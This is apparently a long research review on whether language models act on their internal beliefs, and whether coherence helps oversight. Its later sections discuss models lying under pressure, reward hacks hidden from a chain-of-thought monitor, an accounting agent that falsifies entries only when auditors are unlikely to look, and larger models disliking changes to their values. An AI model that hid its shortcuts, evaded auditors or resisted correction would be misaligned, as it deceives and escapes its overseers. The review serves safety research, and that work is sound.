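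Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, give an example closer to decisions. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong answer planted at an earlier step. Given one corrupted and one clean problem, a linear probe gave the corrupted one the higher reading more than 98% of the time. Yet among the corrupted problems, the probe's reading predicted no better than chance whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. Without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their replies.

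This doesn't prove that the models ignored the error. The probe reads high on nearly every corrupted problem, so it can't distinguish the problems a model recovers from, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. A more telling result is that when the researchers had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error in 32% to 39% of cases, down from nearly all, but the final answers were no more accurate. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information can be read from the activations, and they leave intervening on the activations to later work.

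### Four tests for a trained recommender

Tsvilodub and colleagues did intervene when they examined Qiu and colleagues' two flight recommenders. Both are versions of Gemma 2 9B made by supervised fine-tuning. The Bayes-trained model imitated the ideal assistant, and the answer-trained model imitated users' true choices. In their study, a model must meet four requirements to count as a Bayesian decision maker, each harder to meet than the one before.

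| Requirement | Measure | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like the ideal assistant | Recommends the same flight | 84% | 69% |
| Represents the right beliefs | Divergence from the ideal belief after four and five rounds (0 is perfect) | 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.40 and 0.45 |
| Acts on those beliefs | Responds correctly to an injected belief (0.5 for never responding) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
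| Turns them into choices correctly | Accuracy gained by making the choice outside the model | 2 points | 9 points |

For the second requirement, the researchers trained probes to read the model's belief about each of the user's four preference weights. If P(w) is the probability the ideal assistant gives to a weight w, and Q(w) the probability the probe reads from the model, the divergence is

Σ P(w) × log [P(w) / Q(w)]

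which is zero when the two match. Giving all five possible weights the same probability would score between 0.62 and 0.77 after four rounds, depending on the feature. Probes on the original Gemma model did little better than that. Both kinds of training therefore gave the model readable beliefs about the user, though imitating the true choices produced less accurate ones.

The researchers tested the third requirement by injecting a belief into the model, such as a strong dislike of long flights. They averaged the model's activations over the 500 training examples in which the ideal assistant held that belief most strongly, then mixed this average in equal parts with the activations for about 30 tokens across eight layers. A model that acts on its belief should then switch to another flight exactly when the ideal assistant would, and choose the same one. The score averages the model's accuracy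 on cases that call for a switch and its accuracy on cases that don't.

The Bayes-trained model mostly responded to the new belief as it should. A random pattern of the same size barely changed its recommendations, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. When the model failed, it usually kept its original recommendation. It switched in 66% of the cases where the new belief differed least from the old one and 88% of those where it differed most. The answer-trained model scored about the same as if it had never switched, even though probes could read a belief from it.

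The researchers also exchanged the two models' beliefs by copying activations between them. Receiving the Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised the answer-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, while the reverse exchange lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore help, but if the models had differed only in their beliefs, the answer-trained model should have risen to about 0.77. Activations copied from one network may also work poorly in another, which would lower both scores.

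### Beliefs that the choices left unused

The fourth test avoids that problem by choosing the flight outside the model. The researchers put the beliefs read by the probes into the ideal assistant's expected-utility formula and recorded which flight scored highest. With the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, the formula's choice matched the ideal assistant's 86% of the time, only slightly more often than the model's own recommendations did (84%). With the answer-trained model's beliefs, it matched 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own recommendations, so the answer-trained model held information about the user that it did not use in its recommendations.

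The Bayes-trained model leads the other by 15 points when the models choose for themselves and by 8 points when the same formula determines both models' choices. This suggests that roughly half of its advantage comes from better beliefs and the rest from making better use of them.

The evidence is weaker for other base models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the formula added 3 points for the Bayes-trained version and 10 for the answer-trained one, much as with Gemma. With Qwen2.5 7B, it added 7 and 6, so the two versions used their beliefs about equally well, and injecting beliefs into the Bayes-trained version had almost no effect. The researchers also chose the injection settings to suit the Bayes-trained Gemma model, so the answer-trained model might have responded to injection at other layers or tokens.

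There is also a problem with the standard of comparison, because the two training signals call for different decision rules. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user slightly prefers flight A, valuing it at 1.0 and flight B at 0.9. There is a 40% chance that the user values B at 1.0 and A at nothing. The expected utilities are

flight A: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

flight B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94

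The ideal assistant recommends B. But A is more likely to be the user's favourite, so a model that imitates true choices learns to recommend A. That model could base its recommendation entirely on its belief and still score lower. This difference may account for some of the nine unused points, but it is unlikely to explain why the model barely responds to injected beliefs, since a model that recommends the likeliest favourite should also change its recommendation when its belief about the user changes.

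### Splitting regret in a grid world

The flight models answer without writing any reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* studies OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which reasons at length before each move. The model has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a fully visible grid of 81 squares. The paper covers 3,194 moves and divides the loss from each into two parts.

The student's case shows how the division works. At a 20% chance of leaving, withholding support has an expected cost of 200, and offering it costs 80. Someone who knew what the student would do could avoid both mistakes and pay nothing. A model that withholds support therefore has an expected regret of 200. Of this, 120 comes from not choosing the better action given its belief, and 80 from not knowing the outcome. In general, let V(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, let a* be the action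 the model takes, and average over the model's belief about the state:

belief-action gap = max over a of E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a*)]

value of knowing the state = E[max over a of V(s, a)] − max over a of E[V(s, a)]

The two add up to the expected regret. In the grid world, the belief comes from probes for the model's position, the key and the door. The values come from inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the values that best explain the model's moves. The researchers measured everything twice, once when they made the model move immediately and once after it had reasoned.

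| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning seemed to bring the model's moves into line with its beliefs while making those beliefs vaguer, but the gap between moves and beliefs may have narrowed simply because the inferred values fitted the later moves better. Those values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. If the values describe the model's preferences badly, its moves will seem to contradict its beliefs even when they don't.

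The position probe was often wrong. In states it had not trained on, it identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, although its first guess was usually at most one square away. A vaguer belief can shrink the gap without any change in behaviour. For example, if the probe put the student's chance of leaving at 9.1%, both actions would be equally good under that belief, and the gap would be zero whatever the model did. The gap also fell when the researchers kept only moves for which every probe was right, but this check is weaker than it appears because nearly all of those moves must have come from states in the probes' training data.

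### Settling on a move early

The paper's evidence about when the model settles on a move doesn't depend on the inferred values. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per move and made the model answer immediately. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through, so much of the reasoning that seemed to lead to the choice came after it. When the text announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

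Corrected beliefs about its surroundings explained few of the changes in the model's preferred move. The researchers asked the model six questions about those surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. However, the whole grid was in the prompt, so the hard part was finding a route. The model could have changed its mind about the route without learning anything new about the walls.

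Editing the text changed the move far more often than editing the activations. When a sentence was added claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice every time its confidence in the move it finally made was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that confidence was at least 95%. Steering the activations towards a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

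These edits targeted the choice of move and did not give the model a false belief about where it was, so they don't test whether such a belief would affect its actions. They were also narrow. The flight recommender didn't respond to an edit at a single token and layer either, and changed its recommendations only when the researchers edited many tokens across several layers.

### Models without special training

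Other researchers have changed the choices of models not trained for the task by altering their internal activity. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions and let it decline to answer. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to declining and questions where it barely did. Adding this difference to the model's activity, or subtracting it, moved the share of questions it declined between 7.0% and 66.5%.

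The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence. But they measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, both taken from the model's output at the moment of choice. The model declines when that option has the highest probability, so this measure largely duplicates the decision. Their behavioural result is less circular because it uses GPT-4o's confidence in an answer recorded when it had no option to decline. That confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later decline than the question's difficulty or wording.

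Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, told models falsehoods, for example that the capital of France is New York. Representations of Paris and New York then competed inside the model. Strengthening the one the model had not chosen shifted its final answer in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This includes cases where the shift was too small to change the answer. The belief and the action also have the same content here, since a representation of Paris leads to the answer "Paris". To go from a 20% chance of dropout to an offer of support, the model must also consider the costs.

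### Supervision that makes the action depend on the belief

The flight experiment suggests that the choice of training examples can determine whether a model acts on its belief. The ideal assistant's recommendations all follow a rule that derives the choice from the belief. Users' true choices often break that rule, since even in the fifth round the assistant picks the user's favourite only 81% of the time. Training on those choices would make the connection between belief and choice harder to learn.

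Yamin and colleagues' training examples also fit such a rule, which is a reason to hope that their models learned to act from their beliefs. But the researchers measured only what the models wrote, so the models could instead have learned to produce a matching probability and action separately.

Teaching a model about the state of the world may also help it act on its beliefs. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to solve Rubik's Cubes. Some learned only to predict good moves, while others also learned to predict the colours on the cube after each move. The researchers then replaced a network's representation of the cube with that of a different cube. Networks with the extra training more often chose a move that suited the substituted cube, so their moves depended more on what they represented. They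 also gained more from later reinforcement learning. But the researchers report these edits only for networks before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this experiment whether reinforcement learning strengthened or weakened that dependence.

Reinforcement learning can produce actions that depend on internal plans, at least in a small game-playing network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes could predict where the agent would push each box later in the game, and altering those plans changed what it did. The agent had no built-in planner and no examples of plans to imitate. However, it is not a language model, and it sees the whole board, so its plans don't show how it would act when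 an outcome has a 20% chance.

For language models, there are only indirect hints. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) looked at factual questions that models had failed to answer correctly in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the success rate on these questions, apparently by rewarding the rare occasions when a model recalled a stored fact. This resembles the nine points that the answer-trained flight model left unused, and it suggests that rewards can teach a model to use information it already has. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning created many new internal features, while reinforcement learning mostly kept and strengthened existing ones. If that holds for decisions, reinforcement learning might strengthen whatever already drives a model's actions, even if it bypasses the model's belief.

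The choice that training favours would also depend on the reward. If the reward for a recommendation were the flight's value to the user, the average reward given the evidence would be the flight's expected utility, and training would favour the ideal assistant's choice. If the reward were 1 for naming the user's favourite and 0 otherwise, training would favour the flight most likely to be the favourite. In both cases the best policy depends on the belief, but neither reward depends on whether the model reached its choice through that belief.

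None of these experiments tests a language model's beliefs in this way before and after reinforcement learning on decisions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning in developing gpt-oss-20b, but the grid-world study has no earlier version to compare it with. A direct test would train a third copy of the flight recommender on rewards and run the same four tests on it. It would also ask each copy to state its belief about the user, since the existing copies never do. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence and its answer probabilities each capture only part of the confidence in its internal activity. A model could therefore act on an internal belief that differs from the one it reports.

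## Whether coherent models are easier to oversee

Most people who supervise a language model never look at its internal activity. A university can ask the model how likely a student is to leave and can see whether it offers support, but usually has little else to go on. Smolin and Wilder argue that beliefs which predict actions would help in this position, because they make decisions legible to users and give tests for deception something to measure against. Written out in full, the case for coherence as a safety property has four premises:

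- An overseer can foresee a model's choices by asking what it believes and how it weighs the possible mistakes.
- Users can set the costs themselves and expect the model to apply them.
- An overseer can catch a lie by comparing a statement with the model's belief, so the model must have a stable belief.
- Training for coherence strengthens all of this without making the model's reports less candid.

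### Asking a model how it weighs mistakes

A single stated probability already predicts most of the strongest models' yes-or-no choices. But if nobody has specified how bad each outcome would be, an overseer can't tell from a 20% chance of dropout whether the model will intervene. The overseer also has to know how bad the model considers each outcome, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the model.

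In their study of revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues tested how good the answers are. They used the same four medical conditions as in their work on elicited beliefs, and the model could again diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Diagnosing and ruling out have expected losses like those of acting and holding back in the student's case, and deferring has a fixed loss.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0.5 for a deferral. The choice with the lowest expected penalty is to rule the illness out if the model puts its chance at 4%, defer at 20%, and diagnose at 60%. Real choices are noisier, so the researchers assumed that the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(−expected penalty), and found the penalties that made the model's actual choices most likely. Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful, because the overall scale depends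 on the amount of noise assumed.

Each model was then asked what its cost ratios were. The table shows how often each model took the action with the lowest expected cost, calculated from its stated probability and a set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred when the prompt included its own earlier probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
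| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs predicted its decisions less accurately than random guessing among the three actions, which would be right a third of the time. Asking about the costs in a specific case instead of in general hardly helped. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a miss than a false alarm.

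The researchers fitted the inferred costs to the same choices those costs were meant to explain, which biases the comparison in their favor. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings. A model that always deferred would match a low deferral cost perfectly without weighing anything, so a high score in the middle column isn't strong evidence of careful decisions.

Putting the models' own probabilities into the prompt made their choices much easier to explain, but it also made them defer less, as though they had become more averse to deferring. The same thing happened when the researchers supplied the true probability. Forecasts of how much the added probability would improve decisions failed if they assumed that the models' priorities stayed the same (the correlation with the actual improvement was −0.26), and worked fairly well if they allowed the priorities to change (0.75).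 An overseer who adds a probability to make a model more predictable may therefore also change its priorities.

So the first premise holds much better for beliefs than for costs. Training on decisions with stated costs wouldn't obviously fix this, because it never requires the model to describe its own costs. Until models can do that, a model's past choices are a better guide than its own descriptions of its priorities.

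### Setting the costs for the model

The same study put explicit costs into the prompt and inferred each model's costs again from its new choices. The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the supplied ones, but often stopped short or overshot. GPT-5 with high reasoning came within 20% of the required change more often than the other models, and its ratio moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. That figure was 25% with minimal reasoning, and higher still for DeepSeek R1.

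In these failures, the models were mostly acting on the wrong costs rather than choosing erratically. When the researchers predicted the benefit of supplying costs by assuming that the model adopted them exactly, the prediction had a correlation of 0.56 with the real benefit. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model had actually adopted. Acting on the wrong costs is the sort of error that training on varied costs ought to reduce.

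Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed more closely, but they tested a newer model and gave it only two options. The supervised training study also supports this premise for small models, at least when the prompt presents payoffs in a familiar way. Decision training addresses this premise more directly than the other three.

### Lies need a belief to contradict

A model that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes and is meant to make someone else accept it. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the claim, for instance by giving it a job in which the truth is inconvenient. Other prompts ask about the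 claim neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims, two related questions check that the answers are consistent. A second model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions.

A model isn't counted as lying if its reply is evasive or if its neutral answers conflict, in which case it has "no belief" about the claim. By this standard, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, so coherence increased with size while honesty did not.

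The scoring may account for some of that decline. Let b be the share of claims on which a model has a belief, and l the share of those on which it lies. The honesty score is then

1 − b × l

Suppose a model has identifiable beliefs about 70% of the claims in MASK and lies about 40% of those. Its honesty score is 72%. If coherence training raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the model just as willing to lie, the score falls to 64%. A model can also score as more honest because its beliefs have become less clear. Scale Labs acknowledges this on its *MASK* leaderboard, and puts evasions and missing beliefs together at about 25% to 35% of responses. The best models now score about 96%, but that figure includes evasions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also gives a normalised score, which counts only claims on which the model's knowledge is identifiable and would be 60%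 both before and after training in this example. Studies that use MASK to judge coherence training should report the normalised score.

Others have used MASK to test ways of making models more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B and raised its score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were smaller on kinds of scenario unlike those used to develop the method, such as made-up statistics. But a model with a high score isn't necessarily bad at deceiving. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had high MASK scores but won about as often as the average model as the impostor in a social game.

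Newer tests cover more than direct falsehoods. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and deceptive replies in six kinds of scenario, including evading with irrelevant truths. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, 19 teams competed in July 2026 to build the best lie detector, ranked on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench.

The most serious criticism of these tests, made by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, is that researchers measure a belief in one context and assume that the model still holds it in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to talk it out of this. Gemini's claim to be Qwen contradicts what it says in a neutral conversation, but it may be better to say that the prompt changed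 its belief than to call the claim a lie.

MASK prompts had a different problem, which is that Gemini seemed to treat them as role-play. It almost always dropped its assigned role when told that it could stop role-playing. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. In one example, it played a secret service agent assuring the president that classified documents were secure, and it included stage directions about its posture. It probably wasn't trying to fool anybody. Ren and colleagues have some evidence that models do lie on these prompts. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. But a model that had only been playing a role would also admit afterward that its statements were false.

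Coherence training could help with one of these problems. If a model's belief doesn't change when only the stakes do, its answer to a neutral prompt is a fairer standard for judging what it says under pressure. In the supervised training study, training reduced such shifts when costs appeared in the prompt, but the study didn't test pressure to lie. Role-play would still be a problem, because even a model with perfectly stable beliefs can take part in fiction.

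### When training changes the report

The fourth premise is the weakest. An overseer values a model's report because it can reveal something the model's behaviour doesn't. If training rewards the report, the model may learn to produce whatever report scores well. The overseer would then see more agreement between the model's reports and its behaviour, but learn less from the reports.

Google came across a version of this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, also fell on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with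 hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

The 61% fall overstates how much disclosure was lost. If the features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched for telltale words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

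A reward for consistency might do the same. Like Google's penalty, it acts on text an overseer relies on, and changing the text can be easier than changing the behaviour. But the reward treats a confession very differently.

| The model's conduct | Penalty on written reasoning | Reward for matching report and action |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | Penalised | Rewarded |
| Takes a shortcut and conceals it | Escapes | Rewarded only if the scorer misses the shortcut |
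| Takes no shortcut and reports none | Escapes | Rewarded |

A consistency reward encourages a model to be candid about its actions as long as the scorer can tell what the model did. The scorer can easily do this for a yes-or-no decision about a student, but it is much harder for a thousand lines of code. If the model takes a shortcut that the scorer can't detect, the reward favours concealing it at least as much as disclosing it.

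The two cases also differ in which text the training affects. Google's penalty affected the chain of thought, whereas a developer can reward consistency between a final probability and an action without training on the reasoning. The supervised training study did train on some reasoning, because some of its example answers included a ready-made calculation. That training didn't punish the model for admitting anything, but a calculation the model was trained to give is weaker evidence of how it reached its decision, even when the arithmetic is right.

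### Which side should move

Suppose a model states a 20% chance of dropout but wrongly withholds support. Training can make the two consistent by changing either the action or the stated probability. If the action changes, the overseer can predict when the model will offer support by asking for its probability. If the stated probability drops to 5% instead, the overseer can predict the model's choices equally well but no longer sees the contradiction that showed something was wrong.

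Training the report is sometimes honest, even though that makes it look like the dishonest option. When the report describes the model's own behaviour, changing it to match that behaviour makes it more accurate. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but a monitor with an accurate description of it would know exactly where the model will refuse too much or too little. This is why changing only the descriptions worked so well in Self-CTRL. A 20% chance of dropout, by contrast, is a claim about a student, and the model's action doesn't determine whether it is true.

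Even for claims about the world, a model's action can be more informative than its stated belief. In the earlier example, the model gave 200 patients the same 20% chance of heart disease, but 30% of those it diagnosed were ill, compared with 10% of those it cleared. Making its choices follow the stated 20% would force it to treat all 200 alike and lose the information that had distinguished the two groups. Changing its reports to match its choices could instead give 30% for the first group and 10% for the second, which would be more accurate. But it could also give 90% and 1%, which agree with the choices just as well, so outcome data are needed to tell which reports are accurate.

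Training a model's standards and conduct together lets them settle on whatever agreement is easiest to reach. In Self-CTRL, this kept most of the benefit of training either one to match the other. But it leaves the overseer without a fixed reference, so it is unclear afterwards whether the model's conduct improved or its standards slipped. Pres and colleagues mention scoring each against the original model's answers as a possible remedy, so that the two can't drift together.

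When a decision has stated costs, it is probably safest to hold the model's elicited belief fixed while training its action, and to change the belief only in response to outcomes. When a model's account of its own habits doesn't match them, training should change the account, unless the habits themselves are the problem.

### Catching a cosmetic fix

If a model's beliefs and actions agree on the training tasks, that can't show whether training changed the beliefs or the actions, so a developer needs checks that weren't used in the reward. The simplest is to keep a copy of the original model and compare its beliefs with the trained model's on new cases, asking both models before mentioning any costs. This would immediately reveal a shift from 20% to 5% in the estimated chance that a student leaves. Finding out whether the shift is an improvement requires outcomes. If 20% of these students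 leave, reporting 20% has an average Brier score of 0.160, and reporting 5% has a worse score of 0.1825. The difference would exceed twice its standard error with a little over 100 students, so a modest set of old records would be enough to show that the new estimate is less accurate.

Comparing a model's neutral answer with the answer it gives alongside its action catches belief distortion, if the test uses costs and wording the model hasn't trained on. Testing whether the model's actions still predict outcomes better than its reports do would catch a model that keeps useful information out of its reports.

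A check on descriptions of behaviour should use new kinds of request and a different judge. Self-CTRL held back two of its ten categories of request and used a separate model as the auditor. The separate auditor matters because the trained model had acted as its own judge.

Testing a model's candour requires tasks with a known shortcut, where a program can detect from the solution alone whether the model took it. Developers should track how many shortcuts the model takes and what share of them it doesn't mention. Google could calculate this share only because it had evidence of hacking besides what the model said. If developers reward the model for passing these checks, or keep only the versions that pass, the checks become part of training and developers will need new ones.

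## Whether coherence makes a model with bad goals more dangerous

A model whose beliefs predict its actions is easier to oversee, but coherence training could also make a model with bad goals better at doing harm. The argument for this risk has three premises: an agent that acts on its beliefs reaches its goals more often than one that doesn't, training a model to be coherent doesn't determine what its goals are, and those goals may be bad because training can produce goals that no developer intended.

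A small calculation supports the first premise. Suppose an agent that keeps a company's accounts values each false entry that goes unnoticed at 1 and each one that an auditor catches at −9. If the chance of getting caught is d, a false entry is worth

(1 − d) × 1 − d × 9 = 1 − 10d

so the agent gains by falsifying an entry only when d is below 10%. It has 100 opportunities, half with a 2% chance of getting caught and half with a 30% chance, and it estimates both correctly.

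| Agent | False entries | Unnoticed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Compares its belief with the threshold | 50 | 49 | 1 |

Both agents make the same number of false entries, but auditors catch the consistent one an eighth as often. It also behaves perfectly whenever an auditor is likely to look. It decides when to make false entries using the same kind of rule that a university uses to decide when to support a student.

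How much danger coherence training would add depends on how inconsistent the model was before. The strongest models already act close to the right threshold in one-off decisions, so training could add more danger in long tasks. The danger also depends on how accurate the model's beliefs are. If the agent put every chance of getting caught at 2%, it would falsify all 100 entries and auditors would catch 16 of them. Training that improves forecasts therefore adds to the danger in the same way, although few people object to it.

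Andrews accepts the second premise, pointing out that a model could satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility while having a terrible belief and a terrible utility function. Training on supplied utilities adds a risk of misuse, because it rewards the model for applying whatever utilities the prompt contains. Someone whose prompt gives little weight to harming people would get more reliable help with harming them, even if the model had no goals of its own.

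### What the coherence theorems establish

Some AI safety researchers have argued that coherence by itself leads to goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out their argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. The researchers cite supposed theorems showing that an agent will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none, unless it acts as if maximising expected utility. They argue that advanced agents won't make such mistakes and so will maximise expected utility. They usually expect such agents to gather resources and resist being shut down.

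Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. For example, a model that offers support only to students whose surnames begin with a vowel perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 when the model does what it would have done anyway and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches maximises a function defined in the same way, yet neither is trying to bring anything about. Predicting that an agent will gather resources requires assuming that it cares about outcomes in the world, which doesn't follow from the mathematics.

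*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it overlooks that an agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed if it is useful to model the agent as a utility maximiser. In the student case, the utility function for the vowel rule isn't useful because it just restates what the model does, whereas a single ratio of costs, combined with the model's beliefs, could predict its choices about thousands of students. By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's finding that one hidden belief predicts many of a model's decisions is evidence of something like goal-directedness, at least within those tasks.

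Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disputes Shah's conclusion. As the title indicates, Grace argues for a tendency toward goal-directed behavior, not a proof of it. This tendency could arise when an agent with some concern for outcomes notices that its choices undo one another, and so has a reason to make them consistent. But this again assumes an agent that already cares about outcomes.

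Training can supply the missing assumption. A reward for winning a game or completing a program depends on what happens at the end, so it favours models that steer towards that end. When the reward is instead for choosing the action implied by a stated belief and a stated cost, the next prompt may reverse the costs, so a model with a lasting preference for offering support would lose reward whenever that preference conflicted with them. Training on one-off decisions therefore encourages goals about students less than training on long tasks encourages goals about results. But it does not penalise the more general goal of getting a high score.

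Thornley's own objection is to the theorems themselves. None of those that people usually cite establishes the first step of the argument.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | An agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result, with the probabilities derived from the preferences | Any link to dominated strategies |
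| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose probabilities break the rules can be led into a certain loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under suitable probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

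Completeness, the most important of the four axioms here, means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent might do neither. For example, someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

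The standard argument against such gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. The person starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, which they don't consider worse. They then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, which they don't consider worse than the album, and end up a dollar poorer. But their preferences didn't require either swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the person would refuse the second swap. Thornley argues that an agent that can foresee the trades can always follow the policy without acting against its preferences.

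In a long reply under the essay, a critic objects that every theorem has assumptions and that plain-language summaries routinely leave some out. The critic also proves a small theorem of the kind Thornley says doesn't exist, showing that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no cycle of preferences in which it would pay for each step. Thornley accepts the proof but replies that having no such cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. They eventually agree on most of the main points, including that the risk argument needs a separate reason to expect goal-directed AI. The critic thinks plausible reasons exist.

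The dispute shows that any coherence a model gains from decision training would not by itself give it goals that persist from one prompt to the next. Whether a model has such goals has to be tested empirically.

### Preferences that grow more consistent with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that no prompt had supplied. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Each pair appeared in both orders. From the answers, the researchers fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each event, so that

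Pr(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability. If the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fitting, the model's answers reflect a fairly consistent ranking.

They did so more accurately for models with better scores on a general knowledge test. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns for three pairs are cycles. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

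Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The size of the first figure depends on the fitting method, though. The researchers modelled the utility of N lives as a × ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is

exp[(b₁ − b₂) / a]

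so a difference of 2.3a in the constants is enough to give a rate of ten to one. The direction of the preference is better evidence than its size.

Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two events had reversed, and measured how its utility for each future varied with the strength of the original preference. Larger models disliked strong reversals more. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes. The measure also doesn't distinguish stubbornness from good values. If a model strongly prefers a cure for malaria to a pet parrot, most people would want it to dislike a future in which it preferred the parrot.

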